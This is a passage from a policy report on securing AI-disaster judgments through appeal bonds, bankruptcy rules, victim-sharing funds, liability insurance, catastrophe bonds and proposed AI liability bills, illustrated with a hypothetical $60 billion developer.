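| Security for the judgment | Judgment creditor receives | Other creditors receive per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9bn | 60 cents |
| $10bn in escrow | $12.4bn | 49 cents |
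| $15bn bond, with $15bn of the developer's cash as collateral | $15bn | 40 cents |
| $15bn bond with no collateral | $15bn | 60 cents (the surety loses $6bn) |

A $25 million bond, the most that Texas could require, would raise the creditor's recovery by only about $7 million.

The creditor without security could recover even less than the table suggests. In a liquidation, punitive damages rank behind ordinary unsecured claims, so if the developer shut down, the creditor would collect $6.75 billion on its compensatory damages and nothing on its $5 billion of punitive damages. A bankrupt company can also reject contracts it no longer wants, which gives the other side an unsecured claim for its loss. If the developer rejected its computing contracts and the suppliers proved $20 billion of losses, the judgment creditor's share in a reorganization would fall from $9 billion to about $6.2 billion.

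#### Recovering recent transfers

A bankruptcy court may undo security that a developer provides shortly before filing. If an insolvent company pays or secures an old debt within 90 days before it files, and the creditor ends up with more than it would have received in a liquidation, the court can generally undo the transfer as a preference. The period is a year if the creditor is an insider. The rule prevents a failing company from favoring one creditor over the rest.

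When a company goes bankrupt, a court can undo its payment for an appeal bond. *Court Avoids Debtor's Payment of a Supersedeas Bond as a Preference* (Di Massa and Hoffman, 2007) describes a Kentucky court doing this in the bankruptcy of a company called Thermoview.

Whether the rule would apply to the hypothetical developer's security depends on the other victims' claims. With $60 billion of assets, $30 billion of liabilities and a $15 billion judgment, the developer is solvent, so posting the security is not a preference. If the same disaster has given other victims claims worth $30 billion, the developer owes $75 billion and may be insolvent, even though no court has ruled on those claims.

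A creditor can reduce this risk by getting the security early, since a transfer more than 90 days before the bankruptcy filing is normally safe from this rule. It should also prefer collateral from someone other than the developer. If an investor backs a letter of credit with its own money and takes no collateral from the developer, the other creditors have lost nothing they could demand back.

#### Why a bond may still pay

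The surety remains liable on its bond even if the debtor goes bankrupt. Under section 524(e) of the Bankruptcy Code, which Schwartzberg quoted in the Texaco case, releasing a debtor from a debt does not affect anyone else's liability for it. A creditor with a sound third-party bond should therefore get its money even if the developer has none, though the creditor may have to wait years.

*Celotex Corp. v. Edwards*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1995, is an example. Bennie and Joann Edwards had won $281,025.80 from Celotex, a manufacturer, over Bennie's exposure to asbestos. Celotex appealed, posted a bond for $294,987.88, and let the surety keep insurance money as collateral. The Edwardses' victory on appeal became final on October 12, 1990, the same day Celotex filed for bankruptcy.

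The bankruptcy judge in Florida barred the Edwardses and other plaintiffs who had won judgments from collecting from the sureties. He reasoned that if the sureties paid, the sureties would go after the insurance money that Celotex needed for its reorganization. He warned of "a carrion feast by the victors in a race to the courthouse." A Texas court let the Edwardses collect anyway. In April 1995, after they had waited four and a half years, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that they had to obey the Florida order unless they got it overturned in Florida. The Court did not decide whether the order was proper.

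The judge did protect the amount of their claim. He made the sureties set aside enough to pay the bonds in full and told Celotex to cover the rest of the judgments. But he also ordered Celotex to bring any challenge to the bonds promptly. Celotex sued the Edwardses and 227 other creditors, arguing that the collateral was a preference for their benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court noted some authority for recovering such transfers from the person who benefits, but did not say whether that authority applied to Celotex.

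Other companies have tried to copy this. Keene, another asbestos defendant, had about 200 judgments against it totaling $63 million when it asked a bankruptcy court to prevent a run on its bonds, escrows and letters of credit (*Keene Corp. v. Acstar Insurance (In Re Keene Corp.)*).

In both cases, the debtor's own assets secured the bonds. That gave the bankruptcy court a reason to intervene, because a surety or bank that paid a judgment creditor could then take some of those assets. An AI developer would probably also secure its bond with its own assets, so the bond might not pay disaster victims promptly.

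### Competition among victims

When Celotex filed for bankruptcy, it had posted bonds for judgments totaling nearly $70 million in just over 100 cases. More than 141,000 other people had injury suits pending against it. If each had won as much as the Edwardses, Celotex would have owed them nearly $40 billion. The judge told Celotex that its bankruptcy plan had to provide for paying the bonded creditors in full, unless the court decided otherwise, while everyone else had to share whatever was left.

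An AI catastrophe could divide its victims in the same way. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects ordinary tort law to govern harm from the most advanced models until legislators regulate them more strictly. Victims usually bring tort claims as separate suits in separate courts, and each court decides what one defendant owes the plaintiffs before it. Some victims will get a judgment in two years, while others will wait longer because their court is slow, their lawyers have less money or their illness takes years to appear.

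Suppose $30 billion is available for victims after the developer's other creditors have taken their share, and the developer owes $15 billion to each of three groups. Group A gets its judgment first, followed by Group B and Group C.

| What happens | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Full security for Group A only | $15bn | $7.5bn | $7.5bn |
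| Full security for Group A, then for Group B | $15bn | $15bn | $0 |
| No security, and the developer loses $16bn before it pays | $4.7bn | $4.7bn | $4.7bn |

If Group A gets full security, its members recover all of their damages, while members of Groups B and C recover half of theirs for the same kind of injury. If Group B also gets full security, Group C recovers nothing. But refusing security altogether is worse for most of the victims, because the developer spends more than half of the money before anyone is paid.

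There is some case for favoring Group A. Its members paid for the experts, took the risk of losing, and may have uncovered evidence that the other groups will use. The law often rewards the creditor who acts first, for example by giving priority to the earliest lien. This argument applies reasonably well to banks and suppliers, who can choose when to lend and what collateral to demand. It is much weaker for victims, who did not choose to deal with the developer and have little control over how fast the courts move.

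Groups B and C are not parties to Group A's case, so the judge setting Group A's security may not hear from them about this problem. The developer has a reason to raise it, because the other victims' claims are a good argument for a smaller bond. But a smaller bond does not help those victims if the developer spends the difference. The judge should reduce Group A's security on this ground only if the developer sets the difference aside for them.

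If the judge knew all the claims in advance, the right amount for each group would be simple:

**group's share = money available × group's claim ÷ all claims**

For Group A, that is $30 billion × 15 ÷ 45, or $10 billion. But if Groups B and C lose their cases, Group A should receive the full $15 billion.

A court could deal with this by holding some money back. The developer would secure $15 billion for Group A. When Group A won the appeal, it would receive $10 billion immediately, and the other $5 billion would stay in escrow until the other cases ended. If Groups B and C both won, they would each get $10 billion from the escrowed $5 billion and the developer's remaining $15 billion. If only one of them won, there would be enough to pay everyone in full, including the $5 billion still owed to Group A.

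This works only if the developer still has the other $15 billion when those cases end. If it might not, the judge should either require security for that money too or release less than $10 billion to Group A at first.

### Ways of sharing the money

#### Class and consolidated proceedings

A class action can cover all the victims in one judgment, but members of an ordinary class action for damages can opt out, and those with the strongest claims have the most reason to. Federal Rule 23 also allows a class without opt-outs when separate suits would exhaust a limited fund. In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected such a settlement for asbestos victims. The parties had not properly shown how much money was available, the settlement left out many claimants, and the company would have kept almost all of its net worth. A developer that wants to stay in business after paying its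 victims would have trouble satisfying *Ortiz*.

Consolidation is easier to arrange. One federal judge can manage pretrial work in cases from across the country, which helps the court estimate total claims and encourages a joint settlement. But consolidation does not cover cases in state courts or make one group of winning plaintiffs share with another.

Victims who combine their claims to share the money fairly can also end up with less of it secured, because a cap like the one in Texas applies once to a joint judgment but separately to each of several judgments. Combining claims would also make Group A wait for a common trial, which is a serious objection if its members are badly hurt and ready to prove their case.

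#### A shared fund

A court or an administrator can instead collect the money in one place and divide it. Courts have done this in maritime cases since 1851. A shipowner that was not personally at fault can limit what it owes to the value of its ship after the accident. The court stops the other suits, sets a deadline for claims and divides the money in proportion to them. The limit is a poor model because a sunken ship is worth very little, but the procedure for dividing the money is sensible.

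After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP agreed to pay $20 billion into a fund over several years. People with losses could apply for payment without suing. This was much faster than waiting for judgments, but BP was a profitable company that could cover claims above $20 billion. The fund also offered some claimants small, quick payments if they gave up their right to sue, an offer that is hard to refuse for someone who has lost their income.

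A fund for AI victims would need either the developer's consent or a statute. Under *Grupo Mexicano*, a federal judge generally can't freeze a developer's assets for people who have not yet won a judgment for damages. A developer facing thousands of suits might consent in order to handle them in a single process, but it will ask for a limit on its liability in return.

#### Security held for all claimants

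The hold-back arrangement for Group A would turn its appeal security into a small shared fund. The main objection is that Rule 62 exists to protect the party whose judgment the court is staying, and nothing in it clearly allows a judge to hold that party's money for other victims. Group A could fairly complain that it lost the right to collect immediately and received only part of the protection that should replace it.

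The *Olympia* and *Dillon* decisions offer some support, since they let a judge consider whether a full bond would endanger the debtor's other creditors. Other disaster victims are creditors in the ordinary sense, even if they have not yet proved their claims. A judge could rely on those cases to set Group A's security at $10 billion and make the developer put another $5 billion in escrow as a condition of the stay. The judge would probably need Group A's agreement or a new statute to give Groups B and C an enforceable right to the escrow.

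If people with little evidence can delay payment just by filing suit, Group A may wait many years for its last $5 billion. To prevent this, a court should set a deadline for claims, require some proof of injury and release the money in stages. Group A should also recover a share of its legal costs from the fund if its evidence helped the others win.

#### Bankruptcy trusts

Of these methods, only bankruptcy can reach nearly every creditor in the country without anyone's consent. The company puts money, and often its own shares, into a trust that pays claims as they arrive. The court can estimate the total value of the claims before juries have decided each case, and it can appoint someone to represent people who don't yet know they are ill.

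Bankruptcy trusts have a mixed record. Manville, an asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and its trust did not begin paying claims until 1988. The trust paid the early claimants in full and soon ran short of money. From 1995 it paid 10% of a claim's value, and from 2001 only 5%. People who fell ill later were therefore left in the same unfair position as Group C, which the trust was meant to prevent.

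A bankruptcy plan also has to settle what happens to people who have not sued yet. Texaco's plan let environmental claims continue as if there had been no bankruptcy. In February 2025, 37 years after the plan, a judge held that Louisiana parishes could still pursue such claims against the company, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Texaco could leave those claims alone because they had not caused its bankruptcy. A developer that went bankrupt over a disaster could not do the same with later victims of that disaster, because investors would not fund a company that still owed those victims an unknown amount.

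Congress gave asbestos companies a special procedure for sending future claims to a trust, but that procedure does not cover AI. Since *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), a bankruptcy court generally cannot release a company's owners or partners from victims' claims without the victims' consent. The ruling protects victims' right to sue a wealthy investor or parent company, but it gives those backers less reason to contribute to a trust.

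Group A would object most strongly to a trust. Its members might have won at trial and on appeal, and would then have to share the money with people who have not yet filed a claim. If they hold valid security, though, they keep its value, and the trust would share only what remained. A judge who wants all the victims treated equally therefore cannot leave that to a later bankruptcy court. Before setting security in Group A's case, the judge should require the developer to disclose every pending and threatened claim from the same disaster, with an estimate of the total.

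## Comparing a developer's assets with the harm it could cause

A judge can use a list of every claim against the developer to estimate how much it may owe, but not whether it could ever pay. If the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay what it owes, its victims will not be fully compensated however much security the judge requires. Economists who study this problem worry about prevention as well as compensation, because a company that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to avoid one.

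### How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

The standard model comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company chooses how much to spend on precautions, and more precaution lowers the probability *p* of an accident that would cause harm *H*. The best choice for society minimizes the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm, *p* × *H*. But the company cannot pay out more than its assets, *A*, so it faces a smaller bill:

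**expected liability = p × the smaller of A and H**

Suppose the hypothetical developer, with $60 billion of assets, is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $600 billion of harm. The expected harm is $6 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $600 million. A precaution that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would prevent $3 billion of expected harm. It would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $300 million, so a developer that considered only its liability would not take the precaution.

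A developer's incentive to take precautions stops growing once the harm is as large as its assets. A developer with $60 billion in assets would spend up to $300 million to halve a 1% risk of $60 billion of harm, and the same amount to halve a 1% risk of $600 billion. A precaution that cut the harm from $600 billion to $100 billion would save it nothing, because it would lose all its assets in either case.

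This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that a company with limited assets has a stronger incentive to take care under negligence, because enough care removes the liability completely instead of just making it less likely. A company may therefore take reasonable care even if its assets are somewhat less than the harm it could cause.

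### Negligence and the threat of insolvency

Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to AI. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two plans for releasing a model. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion under the first plan and $5 trillion under the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the first plan, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the first plan improves its chance of convincing a jury that it was careful.

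In a second example, a developer with $5 billion of assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programs. The table shows the costs and risks from that example and adds totals, some of which are for a developer with $60 billion of assets.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus expected liability, $5bn developer | Cost plus expected liability, $60bn developer |
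|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $610m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $350m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $260m |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the $5 billion developer would choose the basic one. If courts applied a negligence rule and accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would switch to it, because paying $50 million and owing no damages is cheaper than $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would keep the basic one and risk its $5 billion. On these figures, a negligence rule therefore helps, but too demanding a standard could undo that benefit when a developer's assets are small relative to the harm it could cause. The $60 billion developer would choose the comprehensive program even under strict liability.

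Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell the executives that good safety practices offer some protection from insolvency. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't make that argument, so engineers and salespeople may have more influence over the company's decisions. This seems plausible, although he offers no evidence of how AI companies make these decisions. He also thinks that liability alone is inadequate for frontier AI and that the government urgently needs to regulate developers before harm occurs.

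### What the model assumes

Shavell's basic model depends on several simplifications:

- The company knows the probability of an accident and how far each precaution would lower it.
- An accident, if it happens, always causes the same amount of harm.
- Precautions cost effort, not money.
- The company has a fixed amount of assets and cares only about its wealth.
- Victims can do nothing to reduce the risk.

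Which liability rule produces more care depends partly on whether precautions take effort or money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that if they cost money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's result. A company would lose the money it spends on safety anyway in a disaster, so precautions effectively cost it less. In theory a judgment-proof company could even be too careful, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can't happen if precautions reduce only the size of the harm.

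AI developers pay for safety with money, so the criticism applies to them. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that the effect is smaller when an accident is less likely. If the chance of disaster is 1%, a dollar spent on safety effectively costs the developer about 99 cents, because it would lose that dollar to the judgment anyway if the disaster happened. That discount is too small to restore the developer's incentive to take care.

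The assumption that the developer's assets are fixed is a more serious problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that the model ignores future profits, which a company would also lose in a disaster. Investors value the hypothetical developer at $300 billion. If a catastrophe would wipe out that value, a 1% risk costs shareholders an expected $3 billion, and halving the risk saves them $1.5 billion. They would then want the company to take the $1 billion precaution, which was not worth taking under the simple model.

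This is a good objection, but half of the expected harm still falls on other people. The same expected profits can also push a developer to release a model early, before a rival does. Trout thinks this race, along with overconfident founders and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it, distorts developers' choices at least as much as their limited assets do. If a judge or legislator forces a developer to hold more money, that will help victims collect, but it may not make the developer much more careful.

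### Two different shortfalls

A developer can fail to pay its victims because it has too little money on the day of the harm, or because it has enough that day but spends it before the appeal ends. In the running example, the developer has $12 billion in cash and a net outflow of $16 billion during the two-year appeal, so it has to raise the other $4 billion by selling assets, borrowing or attracting investors.

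The table compares the two shortfalls for judgments of different sizes. It assumes that the developer raises the $4 billion by selling assets, that none of the spending buys anything lasting, and that its remaining assets would sell at book value. It also assumes that the victims rank equally with other creditors, who are owed $30 billion. The figures exclude interest.

| Harm and judgment | Unpaid if the developer had to pay at once | Further loss during the appeal | Total unpaid |
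|---|---|---|---|
| $15bn | $0 | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
| $100bn | $54bn | $12bn | $66bn |
| $600bn | $543bn | $15bn | $558bn |

The first row looks reassuring only because of the assumption that the assets would sell for their book value. If the assets sold for $27 billion after the appeal, as in the earlier bankruptcy example, a creditor owed $15 billion would lose $6 billion.

An appeal bond mainly prevents the loss of the developer's assets during the appeal. If the judgment were $600 billion, a bond that preserved every dollar the developer had would let victims recover about $15 billion more, but $543 billion would still be unpaid.

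An appeal bond also cannot stop a developer from spending its assets before the judgment. If the case took three years to reach judgment, the developer would lose another $24 billion at its present rate, and a federal judge generally could not freeze its assets before then. Only advance security, meaning insurance, reserves or guarantees that a developer must hold before any harm occurs, could protect victims throughout the case and any appeal.

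### How large the harm could be

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost, so writers on the subject use figures from other disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion. Friedman argues that someone could use AI to release a worse virus or attack infrastructure on a larger scale.

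*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attacks of September 11, 2001 caused about $150 billion in losses in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for deaths and $42 billion for property. It attributes most of the rest to fear that changed consumer behavior. The paper also warns that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage.

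| Event | Estimated loss | Multiple of the invented developer's assets | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, deaths and property | $56bn | 0.9 | Trout and colleagues | Juries might value the deaths much higher |
| AI disaster, direct damage only | $100bn | 1.7 | Trout and colleagues | An illustration, not a forecast |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125bn | 2.1 | Friedman | An attack on infrastructure might do far more or far less damage |
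| September 11, including lost output | $150bn | 2.5 | Trout and colleagues | Depends on how much of the slowdown the attacks caused |
| Coronavirus pandemic, US only | $16tn | 267 | Friedman | A virus made with AI could be milder or deadlier |

These are losses to society, and a developer would owe less than that in damages. Courts rarely compensate people who lost business in a slowdown but suffered no injury or property damage. A developer might also share liability with the person who misused its model, or not be liable at all. The estimates are therefore more useful for judging whether a developer could pay than for predicting what a jury would award.

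The hypothetical developer could not fully pay for any of these events, since its $60 billion also has to cover $30 billion of other debts. Anthropic has roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its IPO. It and Alphabet could probably each pay for a disaster on the scale of Katrina, but no company could pay $16 trillion.

A developer's finances can change faster than a lawsuit proceeds. In 2025 Trout asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. He thought Alphabet and Microsoft obviously could, but that such a bill might well bankrupt many of the startups. Anthropic was a possible exception, he said, because it might be able to raise more money. By October 2026, $20 billion was about a sixth of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. A crash in the industry could reverse that gain just as quickly, so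 a legislator should not exempt a developer from holding security just because it looks rich today.

### AI liability insurance in 2026

Insurance could add to a developer's assets, but Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, writes in Tufts Now that the largest AI companies are struggling to get the coverage they want. She cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much coverage as its potential litigation might require. Some companies have considered "self-insuring" by setting aside investors' money, which protects victims only if the company can't spend that money on something else.

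Insurance policies specifically for AI risks have limits of up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues. That is a third of one percent of the hypothetical developer's $15 billion judgment. These policies are often narrow, and they cover problems such as false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement.

Most existing AI coverage comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage, and it is shrinking. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

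Even a policy without an AI exclusion would pay disaster victims little. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single error. If a policy pays at most $5 million per error and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total, not $250 million. Thousands of people hurt by one defect in a model could have to share a single limit.

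Insurers have reason to be cautious. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions for insuring a risk, including that losses are accidental, the largest loss is limited, and both sides can accept the premium. Losses from an AI catastrophe have no obvious upper limit, and the developer knows much more about its model than the insurer does. One defect could also produce claims from many customers at once, because three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use.

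Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They think businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of coverage by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in that market growing. For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. That would protect insurers from many claims at once but leave victims more dependent on the developer's own money. For the worst risks, they expect developers to need an insurer of their own, special liability rules and government support.

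### Proposals for advance security

#### Minimum assets

The simplest rule would require a developer to own a minimum amount of assets before releasing a dangerous model. If the minimum were $100 billion, the hypothetical developer would have to raise $40 billion first. Shavell shows that such a rule works by keeping out the companies with the fewest assets. In his model, it doesn't change how careful the remaining companies are.

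The rule can also exclude companies that ought to operate. Shavell's 1986 article describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of harm but has expected losses of only about $100,000. If its owner would pay $100,000 for the right to run it, requiring $2 million in assets may shut down a worthwhile business. To address this, Shavell sets the minimum below the full harm in a later article. A company whose assets are only slightly less than the harm it could cause has nearly the right incentives, so society gains little by excluding it.

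For AI developers, the minimum should apply continuously, because a company could otherwise meet it on release day and spend the money within a year. Assets pledged to lenders should not count toward it. A cash requirement would leave money for victims even if it didn't change how developers act. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, and he may be right.

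#### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay in advance for harm it could not afford later. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so their expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes that person buy $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000. Few people would buy that much coverage voluntarily, because most of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

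Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, the customer pays the same premium however careful it is and has less of its own money at risk. Shavell concludes that in this case compulsory insurance may be worse than a minimum-asset rule. This is a danger with AI because an insurer may not know which precautions work or whether the developer is taking them.

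Trout would deal with this by limiting the insurance requirement to catastrophes and having a single specialized insurer provide the coverage, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). An insurer without competitors can inspect its customers and fund safety research without losing business to a laxer rival. Trout would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay within the same company.

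A $20 billion policy would cover the hypothetical $15 billion judgment plus two years of interest, but only about 3% of a $600 billion disaster.

#### The nuclear model

For decades, the United States has used a form of advance security for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear power industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses above that, according to Trout and colleagues.

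*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar regime for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance.

Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a liability cap well above its ability to pay, combined with insurance, would make it responsible for more than it is now. He is responding to the concern that a cap seems to invite recklessness because the developer pays nothing for harm above it. He suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

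The reply works as long as the cap stays above what developers can pay. In 2024, $200 billion was far more than any specialist developer could pay, but Anthropic may now have about that much. A legislature that adopted this idea would need to raise the cap as developers grew richer. It should also hesitate to make the developer the only defendant, because that could stop victims from collecting from a wealthy cloud provider or from the business that used the model carelessly.

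Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can make an industry safer. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and members of the industry's mutual insurer must join a safety organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. But nuclear plants change slowly and resemble one another more than AI models do. An inspector who learned what made last year's AI models safe might know much less about this year's.

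#### Government indemnity

Some disasters are too large for any insurer or industry to cover, and the government will probably help the victims whatever the law says. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that developers should therefore pay the government for this protection in advance. Every developer training a model above a certain computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run, and the fee would rise with the risk.

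Setting the fee is difficult because developers know the most about the risk and have a reason to understate it. The nuclear program avoided this problem by basing the fee on a plant's maximum power output, but this fee gave operators no reason to improve safety except by lowering that output.

Trout would instead survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts are paid more for answers that are more common than the group predicted, so in theory each does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. To keep developers from lowering their own fees, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. It would also make sure that most of the experts were independent, and would fine any who colluded.

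The method may get honest answers, but experts can still be wrong about a kind of disaster that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He wants to spend the fees on public programs such as safety research, so the fees would not build up a reserve for victims. Payment after a disaster would depend on the government's credit, which is much better than a developer's.

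Trout presents the scheme as an alternative to a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil, who would have courts award extra punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest a risk of catastrophe. Developers would then pay for dangerous conduct while they still had the money. But Weil's approach would work badly with some bonding rules. Texas excludes punitive damages from the security, so a developer could appeal these awards while posting almost nothing for them.

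#### Shared liability among developers

Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. State guaranty funds already do something similar when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. Because developers would have to pay for their rivals' disasters, they would have a reason to watch each other and share safety tools.

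A developer might take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. To prevent this, Friedman suggests that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own money, so that it has as much to lose as it does today. He admits that forcing a company into failure could be a mistake if, say, it was close to an important safety discovery. In that case, rivals could pay earlier, as a loan.

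This answers the concern about recklessness fairly well, but the size of the payments is a bigger problem. If the hypothetical developer caused $600 billion of harm, the other companies would have to cover about $543 billion. If five companies split that equally, each would owe almost $109 billion, which could bankrupt several of them and again leave the victims without full compensation. A workable version would probably need to limit each company's share.

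Shared liability would also give the developer's rivals good reason to ask the judge for strict appeal bond requirements, because they might have to replace any money the developer spent during its appeal. They would also understand the developer's finances better than most victims' lawyers would.

#### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster. A separate company holds the money in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a high rate of interest. If a disaster of the kind described in the bond occurs, the money goes toward the losses and the investors lose some or all of it. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

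AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, with lower rates for companies that score better on an independent safety index. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount for taking the risk, so developers would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million annually, the bonds would provide about $350 million to $500 million. It suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

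Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster, by contrast, would probably push down technology shares just as the bondholders lost their money. According to the proposal, investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That would help, but the cost of the bet would reduce their return, so they might ask the developer for a higher rate.

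The wording of the trigger is just as important. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, it may expire before the appeal is over. If it pays when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to certain resources, it may pay when nobody was hurt or fail to pay after a disaster. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that the money goes into escrow when the event occurs and is released when a court finds liability. This would suit an appeal because the money would be out of the developer's reach before the trial began. Since the money came from investors, the developer's other creditors would also have a weaker claim to it in bankruptcy.

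The bonds are too expensive to cover the largest disasters. Trout and colleagues note that the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance coverage, partly because investors must put up all the money in advance. At a yearly price of 10% to 14% of the amount covered, the hypothetical developer would pay $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion a year for $15 billion of protection, increasing its net outflow by about a fifth to a quarter. Protection against $600 billion of harm would cost at least $60 billion a year, which equals all of the developer's assets.

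## Choosing a bonding rule for AI developers

Legislators are deciding when AI developers should pay for a catastrophe, but they have mostly ignored how a court would secure the money during an appeal. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, and that few precedents settle who pays when a rogue model causes harm. Relying on liability law works only if developers pay the judgments against them.

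### The model bill

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would treat developing and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that it was careless or that the model was defective. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, argues that victims can't meet that burden because the companies hold the evidence.

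If several developers contributed to the model, for example by training or fine-tuning it, each could owe the full damages. The bill exempts independent cloud providers and businesses that only use the model, though victims could still sue them under other laws. It also leaves out passive investors and lenders.

The bill has no clause on appeal bonds, insurance or reserves, and it preserves other state law, so existing bonding rules would apply. If two developers jointly owed the hypothetical $15 billion in Texas, they would post at most $50 million between them. The bill lets victims sue individually or as a class, and in Florida the developer could have to post either about $50 million or over $10 billion, depending on which they choose.

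The bill's findings describe harm too large for victims or downstream businesses to absorb or insure, but the bill doesn't ensure that the developer can pay. A state that adopts the bill should add a section on financial security.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, has no such section either, but it would extend joint liability to distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm. If one of them is rich, joint liability could help victims more than any bond from a developer that cannot pay.

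### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly considered the opposite approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would generally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to European Union safety requirements or to testing by a federal agency.

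A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill has no bonding terms. Where its liability shield applied, there would be no judgment for a bond to secure. Many of the remaining judgments would involve reckless or intentional conduct, for which juries are most likely to award punitive damages. The bonding rule for punitive damages would therefore matter more in Illinois if the bill passed.

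Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on February 4, 2026, and Cutinello describes it as an initiative of OpenAI. The Senate extended its committee deadline three times and then, on May 22, sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)). It had not moved again by mid-June.

On June 2, OpenAI published a federal framework that opposed "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. Since SB 3444's shield has conditions, OpenAI could argue that the two positions are consistent. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the framework does not specify a standard of care, who could sue, or whether following the rules would be a defense. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much liability OpenAI would accept.

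### Other AI laws and drafts

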